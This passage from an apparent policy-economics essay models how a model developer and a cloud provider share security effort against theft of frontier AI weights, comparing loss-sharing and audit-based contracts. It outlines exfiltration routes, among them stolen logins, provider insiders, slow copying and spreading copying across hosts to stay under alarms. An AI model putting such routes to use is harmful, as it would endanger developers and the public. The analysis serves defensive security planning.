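This case would fit a thief who has one attempt and always knows which company's defence is weaker. With the quadratic cost, the first best is the same as with separate parts: an effort of 0.3 from each company and a risk of 42%. Under equal sharing, each company can sustain an effort of 0.3 here, compared with 0.15 when the parts were separate.

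A provider that cuts its effort from 0.30 to 0.29 saves about 0.3 in costs. With separate parts, the cut raises the pair's expected loss by 0.3. The provider bears half of that, 0.15, so it makes the cut. With a strict weakest link, the same cut lowers the protection of the whole system and raises the expected loss by 0.6. The provider's half is then 0.3, which cancels out the saving.

Each company is thus fully responsible for any damage it does by slacking, even though both had to work to create the protection. Holmstrom's short proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that output changes smoothly with each effort. The lower of two numbers has a kink where they are equal. If one company does less, protection falls, but if it does more, protection stays the same.

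Legros and Matthews (1993) found the general condition under which a partnership can reach full efficiency, and showed that it holds for Leontief technologies, in which inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring* (Miller, 1997) restates the condition and proves it for two partners. The condition depends on the bad outcomes that either partner could cause by slacking alone. For each of these, the relevant amount is the value of the outcome minus what both partners would spend on effort if each had slacked enough to cause it. If this amount is higher than the joint surplus at the first best for any such outcome, no division of the output can keep both partners working fully.

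The reason, as in Border's longer proof, is that each partner must lose enough from a bad outcome to be deterred from slacking, but together they cannot lose more than the fall in output. Legros (1989) points out in his thesis, *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, that this problem is easier to solve when one partner could not have "mimicked" the other's slacking, because a bad outcome then reveals a partner who did not slack.

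The strict weakest link passes this test. Suppose either company could drop its effort from 0.3 to 0.2. The remaining protection would prevent an expected loss of 60 × 0.2 = 12, and effort of 0.2 costs each company 2, which leaves 8. The joint surplus at the first best is 18 − 9 = 9, so the condition holds at this effort level. It also holds at every other level. Only the lower effort counts, so protection is the same whether one company drops to a given level or both do. The pair could therefore actually choose the imagined case, and by definition it cannot be better for them than the first best.

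The either-failure formula fails the test. If one company alone drops its effort from 0.6 to 0.5, the product of the two efforts falls from 0.36 to 0.30, and the defences prevent an expected loss of 18. Subtracting 4.17 for each company, the cost of an effort of 0.5, leaves 9.67, which is more than the first-best surplus of 7.2. The pair cannot obtain this 9.67, because if both dropped to 0.5, the product would be 0.25 and they would be left with 6.67. But each company is tempted to drop because it hopes to save money while the other stays at 0.6, and no loss share can remove the temptation from both at once. Miller notes that a formula always fails this test when output responds smoothly to each partner's effort, as it does in most of the models economists use.

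Legros and Matthews studied partnerships in which effort determines output exactly, whereas security effort changes only the probability of theft. Their weakest-link result still applies, because it requires only a fixed percentage split, which the loss share β provides. If the provider's unit cost is 80 and the developer's is 100, the provider should bear only 44% of the loss, even though it can defend at lower cost. Both companies have to reach the same level of defence, so the one with the higher unit cost needs a larger share of the loss to motivate it.

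### How fragile the exception is

Hvide (2001), in *Some Comments on Free-Riding in Leontief Partnerships*, examined the effect of randomness in such a partnership. The partners can still avoid slacking if the randomness affects only their joint output, but some slacking is inevitable if it affects how productive each partner's own effort is. He also found that the original result can fail when there is a limit on what partners can be made to pay.

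In hosting, the harmless kind of chance is whether a thief turns up, and the harmful kind is whether a company's own security effort works as well as it intended. Two teams that spend the same on security can end up unequally secure if one misses a patch or hires a careless contractor.

Suppose that each company's real level of protection is its effort plus or minus a small random error, independent of the other company's error. At equal efforts, each company is the weaker one half of the time, so a cut in its effort matters only half of the time. The provider from the running example now expects to lose 0.15 from its cut of 0.01, instead of 0.3. Under equal sharing, the only equilibrium left is the one where both companies choose an effort of 0.15, the same as with separate parts, even if the errors are tiny.

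The other weakness is that a good equilibrium is only one of many. In the example without errors, the two companies could settle on any common effort between 0 and 0.3. Varian thinks it is natural to expect the best of these, since both parties prefer it. He also shows that they will reach it if one party acts first and the other can see what it did, but here effort is hidden, so the second party can't see it.

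Experiments give less reason for optimism. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, had pairs of students each choose an effort between 110 and 170. Each student earned the lower of the two efforts in pennies, minus a cost per unit of their own effort, which was a quarter of a penny in three sessions and three quarters of a penny in three others. Both costs are below a penny, so any common effort is an equilibrium, and both students earn the most when they both choose 170. The students played ten rounds with randomly changing partners. Their first choices were similar at both costs, but by the fifth round those with the higher cost were clearly choosing lower efforts.

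A student who chooses a high effort risks paying for work that is wasted if their partner chooses a lower effort, and they stand to lose more when effort costs more. Goeree and Holt's theory of such choices would predict 0.15 for the two hosting companies as well.

Larger groups can do much worse. Goeree and Holt describe an earlier experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues with 14 to 16 players. When effort was free, 96% of them chose the highest level by the last round. When it was costly, more than three quarters chose the lowest. In *Coordinating under incomplete information*, Asheim and Yoo (2007) cite the same experiment as evidence against assuming that people will find the best equilibrium. They asked whether uncertainty about other players' motives could explain the result, and found that such uncertainty alone rules out neither the good equilibria nor the bad ones.

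The weakest-link case therefore gives a developer and a provider little reassurance. They would have to match each other's effort without seeing it, and each one's effort would have to produce protection without random variation specific to that party.

### Which form fits which route to the weights

Applying these formulas to model weights takes some judgement, but the examples from Hui and colleagues help. An email filter run by a specialist, followed by antivirus software on the client's machines, is a both-failures defence against a malicious attachment. An outside service that watches the network, combined with the client's own ban on USB drives, is an either-failure defence, since a thief can take the data by either path. They also put products that the client must set up correctly in the either-failure group. A provider's two-step login fits there, because it gives no protection if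 the developer forgets to switch it on.

The next table applies the same reasoning to weights.

| Route | What must go wrong | Closest form |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen developer login with permission to read the weights | The developer loses control of an account | Either-failure |
| Provider insider with access to running machines | The provider's vetting or access controls fail | Either-failure |
| Slow copying over the network | The provider misses the traffic, or the developer fails to recognise it as abnormal | Either-failure |
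| Theft of encrypted storage, with keys kept by the developer | The provider loses the files and the developer loses the keys | Both-failures |
| Theft of encrypted storage, with files and keys both kept by the provider | The provider loses both | Either-failure |

Preventing login theft is mainly the developer's job, and preventing theft by provider insiders is mainly the provider's. A failure by either company can lead to a breach, because a thief who finds the developer's accounts well protected can try to bribe one of the provider's technicians instead. This either-failure form assumes that the thief can make more than one attempt. If the thief has only one attempt and picks a route blindly, the separate-parts formula fits better.

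On some of these routes, the provider can block logins from unfamiliar machines or stop unusually large downloads, so that theft with a stolen password requires failures by both companies. But this works only if the developer hasn't given the stolen account permission to change those settings.

Provider insiders are harder to guard against in this way. The weights must be in usable form while the model runs, so encrypting the stored files does not stop someone who can read the machine's memory. Hardware that keeps memory encrypted could help if the developer releases the key to the weights only after attestation shows that the machine is running approved software. An insider would then have to defeat the hardware protection as well as the provider's access controls.

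Encrypted storage is the best example of a system that an attacker can breach only by defeating both defences, but this requires different companies to hold the files and the keys, which is not the usual arrangement. The formula also multiplies the two defences' probabilities of failure, which assumes that they fail independently. If both companies rely on the same flawed software, as many users of Nvidia's Container Toolkit did in 2025, an attacker who discovers the flaw could get past both defences, and the formula would greatly understate the risk.

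Strong protection for the stored files does not extend to the copies in use. A thief who cannot read the stored files will look for a running server, so the either-failure form is probably the closest fit for the weights as a whole whenever the thief has time to try several routes. Splitting the keys between the companies would change that only if the running copies were equally well protected.

Extra hosts make the problem worse when one company's failure is enough to expose the weights. If a second provider receives a full copy, and all three companies make the same effort of 0.6 as the original two did, the risk rises from 38.4% to 0.6 × (1 − 0.6³), or 47%. Varian reaches a similar conclusion about weakest links when the parties' costs differ. The party with the highest security costs determines the level of security for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include a party with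 very high costs.

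## What a state attacker changes in the models

The worked examples so far have treated an attack as a chance event, with a probability of 60% whatever the companies did, and have assumed that both companies learned afterwards whether the weights had been stolen. A state attacker can put in more effort when the weights are more valuable, study both companies before choosing a route, and try to leave no trace.

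### How hard the attacker tries

Varian ends his paper with a short model of a defender and an attacker. The defender makes an effort x at a cost of c per unit and gains v if the system holds. The attacker makes an effort y at a cost of d per unit and gains w if the system fails. The probability R that the system holds depends only on the difference between the two efforts, so the payoffs are

Defender: v × R(x − y) − cx

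Attacker: w × [1 − R(x − y)] − dy

The result depends on each side's ratio of cost to benefit, which is c/v for the defender and d/w for the attacker. If the defender's ratio is lower, the defender does just enough to deter the attacker. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to make its maximum effort.

Sharing a loss worsens the defenders' ratios. In the running example, a company that bore the whole loss would have a ratio of 100/100, or 1. Two companies that split the loss equally would each gain only 50 from keeping the weights safe, so each would have a ratio of 100/50, or 2. A state with a ratio of 1.5 would give up against the company that bears the whole loss, but not against the two that share it. Varian covers only a single defender, so this extends his result, using his earlier finding that the party with the best ratio determines how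 well a team defends itself when only total effort counts.

The derivation has a gap. Varian assumes that each extra unit of defence achieves less than the last. Because only the difference between the efforts matters, this implies that each extra unit of attack achieves more than the last. The attacker would then either not attack or use everything it has, and a massive attack might be worthwhile even where a small one would not. The comparison of ratios is therefore a rule of thumb, and it is least reliable for attackers that can afford a very large operation.

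A state's benefit w from a stolen model may be much larger than the developer's loss v, because a state can use the model for things the developer could never sell. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He was warning of a danger to China and didn't mention stealing the models, but an intelligence service that rates them so highly has a reason to want them. The developers' unreleased models may be worth even more. *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 2026) reports that such models have found weaknesses in some of the mathematics used to encrypt information online.

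The benefit of theft also depends on what the state could get in other ways. One alternative is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. According to a joint advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), six Chinese companies have done this to American models, likely with their government's awareness. Developers are trying to prevent this, but as other ways of extracting a model's abilities get more expensive, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. Anthropic acknowledges this side effect, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report.

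AI is lowering the attacker's cost, d. In 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the hackers' tools were relatively unsophisticated and that only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists suspected state-sponsored groups among the attackers the company had disrupted over the previous six months. CyberScoop, a security news site, wrote in its summary of the report that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. But states can use the same tools, and they still have more money and can recruit spies.

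In December 2026 US officials said they suspected hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies with an AI-powered tool called Artex, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The targets included sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. The article does not describe the copying of a frontier model's weights, but it gives reason to doubt that a cloud company's ordinary defences would deter a state.

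Defenders use AI too, so in Varian's comparison it matters whose costs fall faster. In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) judges that attackers have the advantage and may keep it for some time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* instead describes a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage if they act quickly. Both could be right, because a defender can use AI to find a flaw in minutes but is no safer until somebody installs the fix. Under split hosting, that person may work for the other company.

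A determined state also makes hidden effort more damaging. If an attack is certain, a rises from 0.6 to 1. With separate parts, the first-best effort is then 0.5 for each company, and the breach risk is 50%. Under equal sharing, each company's effort is only 0.25, and the risk is 75%. The shortfall in effort adds 25 percentage points to the risk, compared with nine in the original example.

### Which side the attacker picks

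Suppose both companies make an effort of 0.15 and the developer then doubles its own to 0.30. The breach risk falls from 51% to 46.5% if the thief picks a side at random, but stays at 51% if the thief has studied both companies and attacks the weaker one. In the second case, the developer has spent another 3.4 and the thief goes in through the provider. The developer's extra effort would reduce the risk from this thief only if the provider raised its effort too.

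This is the strict weakest link again, but real attackers will sometimes misjudge which side is weaker. Suppose the thief gets it right 80% of the time. A company that raises its effort above the other's then gets only 20% of the benefit, while one that drops below the other suffers 80% of the harm. Under equal sharing, a company that is ahead gains 30 × 0.2 = 6 from each extra unit of effort, and a company that is behind loses 30 × 0.8 = 24 for each missing unit. The marginal cost of effort q is 100q, so neither company wants to move from any common effort between 0.06 and 0.24.

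The breach risk could therefore settle anywhere from about 46% to 56%, whereas with a blind thief it can settle only at 51%. A well-informed attacker can lower the risk, because each company has a lot to lose by falling behind the other. It can also raise the risk, because neither company gains much by raising its effort first. As with the strict weakest link, small random differences in how well each company's work turns out would bring both companies back to an effort of 0.15.

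When a developer adds hosts, a state attacker has more targets to compare. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect, partly because new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security is unevenly developed.

When each attack takes fewer resources, attackers also make more attempts. If the attempts are independent, a defence that stops 90% of them has only a 35% chance of stopping ten in a row. An attacker with enough automated help can work on both companies at once instead of choosing one. This turns a separate-parts breach into an either-failure one, where a failure at either company is enough, so the risk rises even if neither company changes its effort.

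*Managing cloud security in the presence of strategic hacker and joint responsibility* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models a hacker who responds to the defences of a cloud provider and its client. The provider and client share responsibility in proportions that depend on the service. The paper starts with a refund contract, a form of compensation after a breach.

Wu and colleagues found that companies that ignore the hacker's ability to respond will spend too much or too little on security. Both the provider and the client may also underinvest or overinvest relative to what is best for society. The hacker's effort first rises and then falls as responsibility shifts across the types of service. Wu and colleagues connect this pattern to free riding between the provider and the client.

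Overinvestment is surprising because both parties do too little in so many other models. It can happen, for example, when a contract makes whichever company let the thief in pay for the whole loss. Suppose the thief always finds the weaker company and both make the first-best effort of 0.3. Each expects to pay 0.6 × 0.7 × 100 ÷ 2 = 21. A company that raises its effort to 0.31 spends only about 0.3 more and expects to pay nothing for a theft, because the thief will now rob the other one. The other company then has the same reason to go to 0.32. Both end up spending more than the protection is worth, since much of the money only diverts the thief to the other company. Sharing the loss equally doesn't cause this race, because a theft through either company costs both of them the same.

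Wu and colleagues propose two contracts to correct the distortions. In the internal effort-based contract, the provider oversees the client, and the rate of compensation after a breach depends on the client's effort. The promise of compensation therefore need not make the client careless. In the external effort-based contract, a monitoring agency supervises both companies.

Neither contract would be easy to apply to model weights. Under the internal contract, Anthropic would have to let Google, a competitor, inspect its security, and would still not see Google's. The external contract treats the two companies alike, but the agency would need detailed knowledge of both companies' defences, and that would make the agency a target for the same state.

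### When half a defence is no defence

In the formulas so far, more effort by one company always adds at least a little safety, provided the other company keeps up. This may not hold against a state. A company can train its staff to spot fraudulent emails and still be unable to stop an attacker who knows a software flaw that nobody else has discovered. Defence may work only once both companies have reached a high standard.

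In a simple game, each company either upgrades its security to that standard, at a cost of 15, or leaves it unchanged. If both upgrade, the breach risk falls from 60% to 10%. If only one does, the state attacks through the other and the risk stays at 60%. A breach causes a loss of 100, which the companies split equally. The table shows each company's expected total cost, with the developer's first.

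| | Provider upgrades | Provider does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer upgrades** | 20, 20 | 45, 30 |
| **Developer does not** | 30, 45 | 30, 30 |

The developer pays 30 if it doesn't upgrade, whether or not the provider does. If it upgrades, it pays 20 when the provider also upgrades and 45 when the provider doesn't, so it is better off upgrading only if the provider does. The provider faces the same costs, so "both upgrade" and "neither upgrades" are both stable, although each company pays 10 more when neither upgrades.

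Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. An upgrade costs a company 15 either way and saves it 25 if the other company also upgrades, so it is worth making only if the company is more than 60% sure that the other will. A company that put the chances at 50% would not upgrade. If the upgrade cost 10, the same company would upgrade, because it would need to be only 40% sure. The student pairs in Goeree and Holt's experiment behaved similarly, choosing lower efforts when effort cost more.

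Adding a third company makes agreement much harder. If three companies each bear a third of the loss and all three must upgrade, the upgrades cost 45 in total and save 50. But each company spends 15 to save only 16.7, so it must be 90% sure that both others will upgrade. If it treats their decisions as independent, it must be about 95% sure of each.

The good outcome is more robust here than in the weakest-link example with continuous effort, where tiny random differences ruined it. Even if each upgrade had a 10% chance of not working, a company that expected the other to upgrade would save about 20 on average by making an upgrade that costs 15. This assumes that a company cannot secretly make half an upgrade. If it can, it is again tempted to save a little on each part of the work.

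The loss share also matters, because both companies upgrading is stable only if each company's saving covers its cost. This requires the provider to bear between 30% and 70% of the loss. If its share were below 30%, the provider would never upgrade, and the developer, knowing this, would not either.

One way to reach the better outcome is for one company to upgrade first and prove it to the other. Varian suggests that a legal standard of due care, besides making careless parties pay, can serve as a focal point, an obvious choice that each party expects the other to make. OpenAI wants governments to require both model developers and the companies that host and run models to secure the systems they control. In the game above, such a rule would help even a company already willing to upgrade, because it could be more confident that the other would too. The rule would need to be backed by inspections,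 since a company gains nothing from a duty that its partner ignores.

Today's leading developers are closer to "neither upgrades". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is too low to stop a leading state. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's current protections are not meant to stop state attackers with new chains of software exploits, and Anthropic believes that no other frontier developer can stop them either.

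The companies may not be stuck in the worse of two stable outcomes, because upgrading may cost them more than it saves. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official whom Mehta quotes, wants developers to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict what employees can access. Those measures could slow the development of new models, and for a company in a race the delay may be the largest cost. If an upgrade costs each company more than 25 in the example, "neither upgrades" is the only stable outcome, and it is also the cheapest for the pair. Upgrading could still be better for everyone else, because the figures leave out the harm that a stolen model does to outsiders. Better coordination between developer and provider would not lead them to upgrade in that case, but a legal requirement or a subsidy might.

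The threshold is also unlikely to be as sharp as in the game. For example, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, which can slow a state down even if other defences are weak. But a limit on one route does little about a technician who can reach the weights by another, so the value of many measures still depends on the other company's work.

### When nobody notices the theft

Copying model weights leaves the original files in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. A criminal who steals data for ransom has to tell the victim, but an intelligence service gains most if the developer never finds out. AI may help the service stay hidden. CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* quotes a security company's founder as saying that Mythos can break in through a chain of flaws and then, if necessary, remain undetected indefinitely.

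In the separate-parts example, a provider that bears half the loss but expects only half of all thefts to be discovered acts as if its share were a quarter, and halves its effort to 0.075.

The developer's effort depends on whether undiscovered thefts hurt it. If a rival uses the stolen model to win customers, the developer loses money whether or not it learns of the theft. It then bears three quarters of the expected loss and raises its effort to 0.225, which leaves the breach risk at 51%. A state that quietly uses the model for intelligence work takes no customers. If undiscovered thefts don't hurt the developer, its effort also falls to 0.075 and the risk rises to 55.5%. This second case seems more likely with a state attacker, and it gives the developer a reason not to search thoroughly for thefts, since most of its loss would come from discovering them.

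In principle, the contract could make up for undetected thefts with larger payments. If only one theft in five were detected, the provider would have to pay two and a half times the developer's loss to have the same incentive as under equal sharing. But a developer that lost 100 and received 250 would profit from a detected theft. Varian warns that under liability in general, a party may seek to be injured if the payment it would receive is too large.

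The number of thefts discovered depends on how much effort the companies put into detection, and that effort is also hidden. In *Outsourcing Information Security*, Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2014) studied a firm that hires outside specialists both to prevent breaches and to detect them. Neither the firm nor the specialists can be sure whether a breach has occurred. They showed that giving both jobs to the same company, which was the usual practice, creates a significant disincentive for that company to put effort into detection.

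The running example shows why. Under equal sharing, the provider pays 50 for every theft that is discovered. With a breach risk of 51%, raising the share of thefts discovered from 50% to 60% would add 2.55 to the provider's expected compensation payments, on top of the cost of searching.

Some security experts recommended hiring one company for prevention and another for detection. Cezar and colleagues found that this eases the problem but creates others. The interests of the client and the two companies no longer align, and the client loses the benefit of having one company do two jobs that support each other. The result may be worse than giving one company both jobs. Cezar and colleagues also propose a contract that improves on both arrangements in several respects.

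In split hosting, the provider's reluctance should depend on timing. A slow copy of the weights can take months. A provider that notices the copying before it finishes can stop it and avoid paying anything, so it has a good reason to watch its outgoing traffic. Once the copy is complete, evidence of it can only cost the provider money. A developer can therefore expect more help from its provider in catching a theft in progress than in searching old records for one that succeeded.

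Moving detection to the developer or to an outside company would remove that conflict, but whoever took over would need both the provider's traffic records and the developer's list of expected transfers. An attacker can exploit any gap between the two. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies in the distillation campaigns spread their requests over several providers and platforms so that no single one would detect them. A state copying weights from several hosts could likewise take a small part from each, too little to trigger an alarm at any of them.

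## Contracts that could restore full effort in theory

Both companies will make full effort only if each faces the whole loss from a breach, which is impossible if they split it. A contract can avoid this problem by making the provider pay someone other than the developer after a breach, or by making compensation depend on security work that somebody checks afterwards. Either method can restore full effort in theory, but only if somebody notices the theft and the provider can afford to pay.

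### An outsider who collects the penalty

Holmstrom's own remedy was to stop dividing the whole output among the team. In a typical scheme, given by Border, each member gets a fixed payment that more than compensates for their effort if output reaches the first-best level. If output falls even slightly short, nobody gets anything. Nobody slacks, because doing so would lose them the whole payment.

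If output fell short, though, the members would all rather cancel the contract and share what they had made. Rasmusen explains that to make the threat believable, they have to promise the output to an outsider, who will insist on collecting it. Holmstrom thought that this need for an outsider to collect the penalties gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships.

An all-or-nothing penalty would be too harsh for stolen weights, because in the separate-parts example a breach happens 42% of the time even when both companies make their first-best effort. A milder version restores that effort. After a breach, the developer bears its own loss of 100 without compensation, and the provider pays another 100 to an outsider. Because each company faces the whole loss, each makes an effort of 0.3 instead of the 0.15 it makes under equal sharing, and the risk of a breach falls from 51%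 to 42%.

*Anti-Insurance* (Cooter and Porat, 2001) shows how to make such a deal attractive to everyone. The outsider pays in advance for the right to collect the penalty. In the hosting example, that right is worth 42 on average, so competing outsiders would offer about 42 for it. The developer and provider together receive upfront what they expect the provider to pay later, and their joint cost falls from 53.25 to 51. The contract is called anti-insurance because it does the opposite of ordinary insurance, which spreads risk and weakens the incentive to take care.

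Such contracts have little precedent. Cooter and Porat cite an 1861 Louisiana case in which hat sellers had agreed to close on Sundays and to pay $100 to an orphanage if they broke the agreement. The orphanage sued a seller who had opened on a Sunday, and the court dismissed the suit. In the diamond trade, arbitrators sometimes order a trader who breaks a contract to donate to charity as well as compensate the other side.

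Cooter and Porat also point out that the victim has little reason to report a loss. Suppose only the two companies know about a theft. The provider owes the outsider 100, and the developer gains nothing by speaking up. If the provider pays the developer 50 to keep quiet, each is 50 better off. If the companies expect to make this deal, they in effect share losses equally again, and their efforts return to 0.15. The deal would be illegal, and the outsider could offer rewards for reports, but if a state steals weights quietly, few other people could expose the theft.

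### Why the outsider might want a theft

Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) raised a more basic objection in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*. They asked why firms spend so much on supervising workers when an outside party that collects penalties would be cheaper. They answered that the outside party has a moral hazard problem too, because it earns more when the team fails.

*階層組織の失敗* (鵜野 2024), a Japanese review of the debate, sets out the argument step by step. In a small example that illustrates it, two members are supposed to produce 100. If they do, each gets 45 and the outsider keeps 10. If they produce 99, the outsider keeps it all. The outsider can secretly offer one member 46 to slack a little and still keep 53, while the other member gets nothing for their work.

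In the hosting example, the outsider could secretly sell the developer insurance, promising to pass on the 100 it collects after a theft. It would not need to see whether the developer slacked, because a fully insured developer makes no effort. That saves the developer 4.5, and the provider's penalties cover the cost of the extra thefts. The risk of theft goes back to 51%.

Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, designed a way to pay the outsider that removes the temptation. According to 鵜野, Gaynor's replies included letting the team dismiss an outsider after a shortfall, making outsiders compete for the job, paying the outsider a fixed fee, and giving the forfeited output to charity.

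According to 鵜野, critics answered each of these points. A team that can dismiss the outsider can also pressure it to hand the penalty back. An outsider on a fixed fee has no reason to do the job well. A charity that receives the forfeited output has the same reason to bribe someone as the original outsider. And if bad luck can cause a shortfall, a shortfall does not prove that anyone cheated. The last point is decisive for stolen weights, because a large risk of theft remains even when everyone makes an honest effort.

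A government might be a better outsider. Hui and colleagues describe "reverse insurance", in which a third party, usually the government, pays the client its expected loss in advance and collects from the provider after a breach. If a foreign state could use the stolen model against that government, the government would probably lose more from a theft than it collected from the provider, so it would have no reason to encourage one.

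### Paying the provider's other customers

The outsiders could also be the provider's other customers. *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2013) studies a security company that protects several clients. It first shows that the usual contract, which refunds the client that suffers the breach, cannot produce the first best, for the same reason that a loss share cannot.

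They also found that the problem remains if the provider must make an extra payment to an outsider, or destroy money, after each breach. This result differs from Cooter and Porat's because here the outsider pays nothing in advance. The appendix to *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* proves that the provider will offer the terms that are best for itself and its clients, ignoring what the outsider receives. In the hosting example, the developer and provider would have to give away 42 on average to save 2.25.

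Lee and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps the money among the provider and its clients. Suppose a cloud company hosts developers A and B, and neither developer's security affects the other's. If a thief takes A's weights, the provider pays B the amount of A's loss, and if a thief takes B's weights, the provider pays A the amount of B's loss. The victim gets no compensation, so the victim and the provider each bear the full amount of the loss. The money A receives after a theft from B doesn't make A careless, because A's effort doesn't affect whether B's weights are stolen.

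If both developers and the provider fit the separate-parts example, each developer expects to receive 42 from these payments, and the provider can add 42 to each fee. All their efforts rise to 0.3. Holmstrom's theorem does not rule this out because it applies to a team that divides a single output, whereas here a theft from one developer triggers a payment to another, whose own result is separate. With more than two clients, the provider divides each payment equally among those that did not suffer that breach. The contract restores full effort regardless of how the provider and its clients divide the gains.

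If A's carelessness could also help a thief reach B, A might profit from being careless. Lee and colleagues adjust the payments to account for this, so the client that suffers a breach may also have to pay the others.

The contract would be awkward for AI developers, because a provider's other large customers may be their competitors. A developer that announced the theft of its weights would get nothing, while the provider would have to pay a rival. Two developers could also privately agree to hand each other's payments back, which would turn the contract into a full refund and remove their reason to take care. A data centre with one tenant has no other customers to pay. None of the eight security providers whose contracts Hui and colleagues surveyed used such a contract.

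### Full compensation for a developer that met a standard

Hui and colleagues start instead from the observation that an investigation after a breach can often reconstruct what security work a company did, even if nobody could judge that work beforehand. In one of their examples, federal auditors had warned the health insurer Premera Blue Cross about inadequate security procedures three weeks before a data breach in 2014. Holmstrom's theorem covers only contracts in which pay depends on the outcome, so it no longer applies if pay can also depend on effort, even just one side's.

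Their threshold contract sets a minimum effort T for the client, which is the developer in split hosting. After a breach, the provider pays

β = 1 if q_D ≥ T, and β = 0 if q_D < T

with T equal to the developer's first-best effort. In the separate-parts example, T is 0.3. The provider expects the developer to reach it, and so expects to pay 100 for any theft. That gives the provider its full reason to take care, and it makes an effort of 0.3 without anybody inspecting it.

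If the developer makes an effort of 0.29, it saves about 0.3 in costs but loses compensation worth 42 on average. It will not go above 0.3 either, because the provider already covers the whole loss. Both parties therefore make the first-best effort, and the provider recovers the expected compensation through its fee. In the either-failure example, the threshold is 0.6, and the contract lowers the risk from 54.6% under equal sharing to 38.4%.

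The contract can also account for some harm to others. Hui and colleagues show that if a breach of one client causes losses for the provider's other clients, the provider only needs to set a higher threshold.

Unlike the contracts that pay an outsider or another customer, this one gives the developer a reason to look for thefts and report them, because a developer that met the standard recovers its whole loss. But the provider saves 100 after a discovered theft if the investigators find that the developer fell short. The two companies would need an investigator they both trust and would have to agree in advance on what the standard requires. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the threshold is not trivial.

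### Compensation that varies with effort

The other contract from Hui and colleagues avoids the sudden loss of all compensation. It reduces the payment gradually as the developer's effort falls, according to the formula

β = P(q_D*, q_C*) / P(q_D, q_C*)

where the asterisks mark first-best efforts. The top of the fraction is the breach risk if both companies do their full part. The bottom is the risk with the developer's actual effort.

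In the either-failure example, a developer that makes its full effort of 0.6 receives full compensation. If it lowers its effort to 0.3 while the provider stays at 0.6, the risk rises from 38.4% to 49.2%, and the provider pays only 38.4/49.2, or 78%, of the loss. The developer suffers more thefts but receives less for each, so its expected compensation is 38.4 either way. Because its effort can't change that amount, the developer bears the full cost of any extra risk it creates. The provider also faces the full loss, because β is 1 when the developer makes its full effort.

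This contract needs much more information than the threshold contract because investigators have to measure the developer's effort exactly and estimate how much it changed the risk. Hui and colleagues note that a company fighting off an attack may lose useful records, and that some attackers flood a victim's network with traffic to distract its staff from a quieter intrusion. For model weights, the two companies would also have to agree on the probability that a state would have succeeded against better defences, and nobody knows that probability.

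### How accurate the audit has to be

Hui and colleagues then let the auditors make mistakes. In their model, an audit never overstates the client's effort but may understate it by anything from zero to ε, with every amount equally likely. An audit could understate effort because its checklist leaves out some of the client's precautions or because an attacker has deleted logs.

The provider can allow for such errors by lowering the threshold by ε, so that a developer making its full effort always passes. The danger is that the developer will now do slightly less and hope to pass anyway. If it falls short by a small amount s, it fails the audit with probability s/ε. It loses v only if there is a breach and it fails the audit, so slacking costs it Pvs/ε on average. It saves s times the marginal cost of effort, which at the first best equals v times the fall in risk from a little more effort.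 The loss v cancels out, and slacking does not pay as long as

ε < P / (−∂P/∂q_D)

The right side is the breach risk divided by the marginal effect of the developer's effort on that risk. In the either-failure example, it is 0.384/0.36, or about 1.07. Effort runs only from 0 to 1, so the contract would still work even if the audit were very poor. It could pay any developer that showed some effort.

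But the limit shrinks as security improves. The next table shows what happens in the either-failure example as the value of the weights rises and everything else stays the same.

| Developer's loss | First-best effort of each | Breach risk | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 38.4% | 1.07 |
| 150 | 0.90 | 11.4% | 0.21 |
| 165 | 0.99 | 1.2% | 0.02 |

The contract deters carelessness by denying the developer compensation if an audit after a breach finds that it was careless. When breaches are very rare, the developer is unlikely to face an audit, so only an extremely accurate one can deter it from cutting corners. The contract therefore tolerates audit errors best where security is poor. Frontier weights need a contract that tolerates them where security is strong, because a single theft cannot be undone and the aim is to make the risk very small.

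The variable contract is even more sensitive to audit errors. Once the audit can be wrong, the developer's expected compensation usually depends on its own effort again, and Hui and colleagues find that the contract then almost never produces the first best. They suggest this may explain why compensation in the security industry more often depends on a threshold.

### When nobody discovers the theft

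Suppose again that only half of all thefts are discovered and that undiscovered thefts do not hurt the developer. Under equal sharing, these assumptions raised the risk in the separate-parts example to 55.5%.

If the provider pays an outsider or its other customers, both companies act as if the loss were 50 instead of 100. Each makes an effort of 0.15, and the risk is 51%. The variable contract gives the same result. Under the threshold contract, the risk is lower, at 46.5%. The provider's effort falls to 0.15, but the developer still makes its full effort of 0.3, because it would otherwise lose its compensation for the thefts that are discovered.

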